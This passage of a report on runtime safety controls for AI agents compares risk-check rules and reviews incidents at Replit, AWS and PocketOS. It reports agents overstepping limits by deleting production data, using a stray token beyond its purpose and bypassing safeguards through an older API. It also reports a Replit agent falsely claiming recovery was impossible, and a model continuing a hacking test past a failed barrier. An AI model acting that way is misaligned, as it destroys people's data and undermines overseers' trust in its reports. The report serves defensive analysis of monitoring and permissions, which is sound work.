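where *m*ᵢ is a risk signal, *w*ᵢ its weight and *τ* the threshold. The other makes every check mandatory, so a single failed check blocks the action, and so does a check that returns no answer.

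With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, no single signal can block an action. If the retailer used these values for a wrong order number, an unknown email address and an unread history, the agent could refund the wrong order as long as the other two checks passed. On 174 constructed cases of a coding agent writing files, this weighted rule allowed 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked, while the mandatory checks allowed none of them. The two rules make the same decisions if every signal is 0 or 1 and the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, because any one signal is then enough to block the action.

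A language model from another company then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the checks. The mandatory checks admitted 35 of the 79 harmful cases, and so did the best version of the weighted rule. After Zabolotnii excluded 17 cases that the checks were not meant to catch and corrected for two faults in the test, 16 of the remaining 62 still got through. Both rules used the same detectors, so neither could catch a problem that the detectors missed.

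The proposal also ties each human approval to the exact facts the reviewer saw. If an employee approves a 40-dollar refund and the agent then changes the amount, the approval no longer counts. In 18 hand-written sequences, the full version of the software always chose the correct next step, while a version that kept old approvals and checks after such changes did so in only 13. These tests show how the rules behave, but all the cases are synthetic. On a further 24 simulated episodes, separately written software for the same policy did as well as Zabolotnii's.

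### Replit's deleted database

Three incidents at real companies allow a rougher test of the four parts. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, Jason Lemkin's company. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned nothing, and it kept changing code during a freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

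SaaStr considers the shared database the biggest problem. Lemkin's team had not realized that the agent's development work and the live application used the same database. Permission to edit test data was also permission to edit live data. Policy mining would not have solved this, because the agent had been using the database for days and its write access would have looked necessary.

A simulation might have exposed the failure if a tester had combined a freeze with empty query results. A detector that counted code changes during the freeze could have raised an alarm if some of them came before the deletion. Records could have shown which command deleted the data, and an independent list of restore points would have disproved the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. SaaStr describes that claim as deception but notes that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation. Fortune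 (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might not have known about the recovery options.

Replit's main remedy was an ordinary measure, the automatic separation of development and production databases, which now run on different infrastructure. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the change in a post quoted by NDTV (2025), in which he also called the deletion unacceptable. Replit also introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything, although SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a code freeze.

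### The AWS outage and Kiro

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, failed in one region, and the cause is disputed. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had been working on the system. According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, they said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected.

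Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not to AI. It says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. Oso's *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, an incident list from a company that sold access controls for agents, nevertheless describes the outage as the second of its kind.

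The two explanations are partly compatible. A role with too much access could have allowed the deletion even if, as the employees say, Kiro chose to make it. Amazon's post does not describe what Kiro did. A published log of each command and the identity behind it could settle much of the dispute.

A narrower role would have prevented the outage, whichever account is correct. A dry run could have listed everything the deletion would remove, but someone or something would have had to check the list before the agent continued. Drift detection would probably have come too late to stop a single destructive action. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access, which companies used long before AI agents.

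### PocketOS's deleted database and backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment when it found credentials that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains.

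The backups disappeared too. PocketOS first restored a copy that was three months old, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People were arriving to collect cars from some rental companies that had no record of who they were.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so users could undo them, but its API carried them out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the API.

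The two accounts differ on permissions and backups. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access and that the backups were in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, although the process for creating a token did not make this option obvious. He also says that Railway kept backups at another site, but that the deletion made them appear unavailable. Crane wrote his post before the recovery, so Abdelwahab's later account is better evidence about the backups. Crane's complaint about permissions is still partly valid, because Abdelwahab describes project tokens that limit access to one project or environment but does not say that they can limit it to domain changes.

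Railway's chief executive replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent, which also prepares destructive changes for a person to review. Cursor's agent bypassed those safeguards by sending a request directly to an older interface. A simulation could have revealed the danger if testers had planted a harmless fake token in an unrelated file and let the agent run commands.

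After the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed the change would affect only staging. This is only the model's own explanation, though Crane calls it a confession. The command and the token are better evidence, and they are the same in both accounts.

### What each part could have done

| Measure | Replit | AWS and Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Could expose the deletion if the test included a freeze and empty results | A dry run could list what the command would delete | Could expose the use of a stray token |
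| Tighter permissions | Prevent the deletion if live data has its own database | Prevent it with a narrower role | Prevent it with a token that cannot delete volumes |
| Drift detection | Could warn if earlier changes broke the freeze | Probably too late | Too late unless it can block the call |
| Records | Identify the command and check the claim about recovery | Could show whether Kiro issued the command | Identify the command and the token |
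| Ordinary measures | Separate databases and tested backups | Peer review | Delayed deletion, separate backups and no tokens in ordinary files |

Permissions do best in this comparison because each incident involved a destructive action that someone could have forbidden in advance. But these incidents are not a representative sample, because an agent whose decisions slowly get worse may never make the news the way a deleted database does. Drift detection would be more useful against that kind of gradual decline than the table suggests.

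Each measure works only if its details are correct. PocketOS could have sent all the agent's approved tools through a policy gate and still lost the database, because the agent used a command and a token that it had found elsewhere. To stop this, the limit has to be in the token, the network or Railway's own service. Separate backups would not have prevented any of the deletions, but they do not depend on anyone predicting how an agent will delete the data.

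### Combined platforms in late 2026

Oso for Agents, described earlier, came closest to offering all four parts, although its automatic permission changes may never have left private beta.

NVIDIA announced its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* describes it as an open-source approach that combines agent monitoring, restricted workspaces and access enforcement. Restricted workspaces limit what an agent can do, which is different from narrowing its permissions as evidence accumulates. IT Brew does not list simulation among the platform's functions.

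The main cloud providers were adding the parts separately at the end of 2025. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which became generally available that October, runs agents and records their traces. In December, Amazon previewed a feature that checks tool calls against Cedar rules and another that evaluates agents' work. Microsoft was previewing an automated attacker for testing agents, and in November it announced Agent 365 for listing, monitoring and controlling a company's agents. Google's Agent Engine recorded traces, and its development kit could simulate users. Previews often become full releases within months, so the features in preview then may since have been released.

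| Part | Oso for Agents | NVIDIA's platform, September 2026 | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Advertised | Not among the functions IT Brew lists | Evaluation in preview |
| Automatic tightening | Private beta in March 2026 | Announced access limits, but not automatic tightening | Preview of rules that customers write |
| Drift detection | Advertised monitoring and alerts | Announced monitoring | Preview of evaluations on live work |
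| Records | Advertised | Announced monitoring, which may include records | Available |

A released feature may still work badly. Oso's descriptions include no error rates, and IT Brew mentions no independent test of NVIDIA's platform. Buyers have reason to ask for independent tests, because IBM researchers tested two commercial agent products and were able to run commands on the machines behind both.

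*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026), an academic system, shows how a combined platform can use existing security tools. It lets coding agents build and run scientific computations on shared machines. Each agent works under its user's identity, and the platform can require that user's approval before the agent changes anything. The platform also records usage and gives the agent structured information about failed jobs. In one case study, an agent repaired a computation that had failed twice.

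The mechanisms worked in several case studies, but the researchers did not measure how many harmful actions the controls prevent. The design gives the agent the same access to the shared machines as its user. This makes the user accountable, but it may leave the agent with far more access than one task requires.

A company may not need a combined product. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that organizations can build a sandbox from ordinary network and firewall controls. They still have to check it for openings. Ben Beath of the technology company Avanade requires each agent to have a named contact in case it breaks, which no monitoring product can supply by itself.

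### Better systems or better models

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that safety should depend mainly on the system around the model. They point out that training gives a model tendencies, while a sandbox or permission can block an action whatever the model tries to do. They also want the system to require proof, such as a payment record, before it accepts an agent's claim to have finished a task.

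They reviewed 52 AI safety incidents and judged that a working control outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them. They classified another 11 as partly preventable and only one as mainly a problem with the model's goals. Their examples include the Kiro outage as a disputed case. They also found that 11 of 12 agent systems recorded tool outputs, but only two clearly required evidence before accepting finished work, and one of those two was a benchmark.

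The figure of 40 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already knew how each incident had happened when they asked whether a suitable control could have stopped it. A company has to choose its controls beforehand, and they must not block too much useful work. Some of the incidents involve chatbots that gave false information, and these have little bearing on permissions for agents. As Ng and colleagues acknowledge, proof of completion comes too late to prevent a destructive action.

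The main reply is that an outside system often cannot judge intent. A gate can check that a refund matches an order, but not whether the customer is lying about the lamp. It can allow an agent to delete old test environments, but may have no record that a colleague still needs one. More detailed rules help only if someone can state the relevant facts and the system can check them.

Suppose a model attempts a harmful action in 100 of 10,000 runs, and the surrounding system misses 2 percent of those attempts. Two harmful actions will get through. Halving either the number of attempts or the share that the system misses would reduce this to one. But if the policy permits the harmful action, the system will miss every attempt, and only better decisions by the model or a person will help.

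Earlier incidents support this reply. When the barrier failed in Anthropic's hacking tests, one model stopped after it found evidence that its target was real, while Claude Opus 4.7 continued. The same kind of network error occurred in both cases, but the models' behaviour affected how much harm followed.

Ng and colleagues accept that models and outside controls can complement each other, but say that a model's guidance is not enough where actions have serious consequences. To the objection that a much more capable system might get around external limits, they reply that such a system could also deceive its evaluators, so training alone would not be sufficient either. This is a good argument against relying only on training, but it doesn't show that the external limits would hold.

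### How much people can review

When neither a rule nor the model is reliable enough, the usual solution is to ask a person. At an event in October 2026, two US officials disagreed about how far agencies can rely on this (MeriTalk, 2026). Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cuts and limited contract support. He preferred to restrict the agents' privileges, monitor the agents continuously and have them report back.

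The two may partly mean different things, since a person can supervise an agent and stop it when necessary without approving every action. But the two disagree about what should happen when there are too few reviewers. Suppose the retailer's agent sends 12 refunds an hour for approval and one employee can check 10. After an eight-hour shift, 16 refunds are left unchecked. The software can then approve them automatically, without human review, or leave customers waiting for their refunds.

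Zabolotnii's rule is to hold or stop an action if no qualified reviewer can check it before the deadline. That is safer for a database deletion, but it can cause harm in a hospital, where delaying an order may delay care. Zabolotnii therefore recommends limits on service delays and a named person responsible for a safe fallback.

Approval fatigue makes reviewing every action even less dependable. The retailer can require approval only for payments above a limit and actions it cannot undo, and check samples of the rest afterwards. In the Replit and PocketOS cases, a person could have prevented the loss by reviewing a small number of production deletions, provided the agent had no other way to delete the data. Even a short-staffed company could probably sustain that much review.
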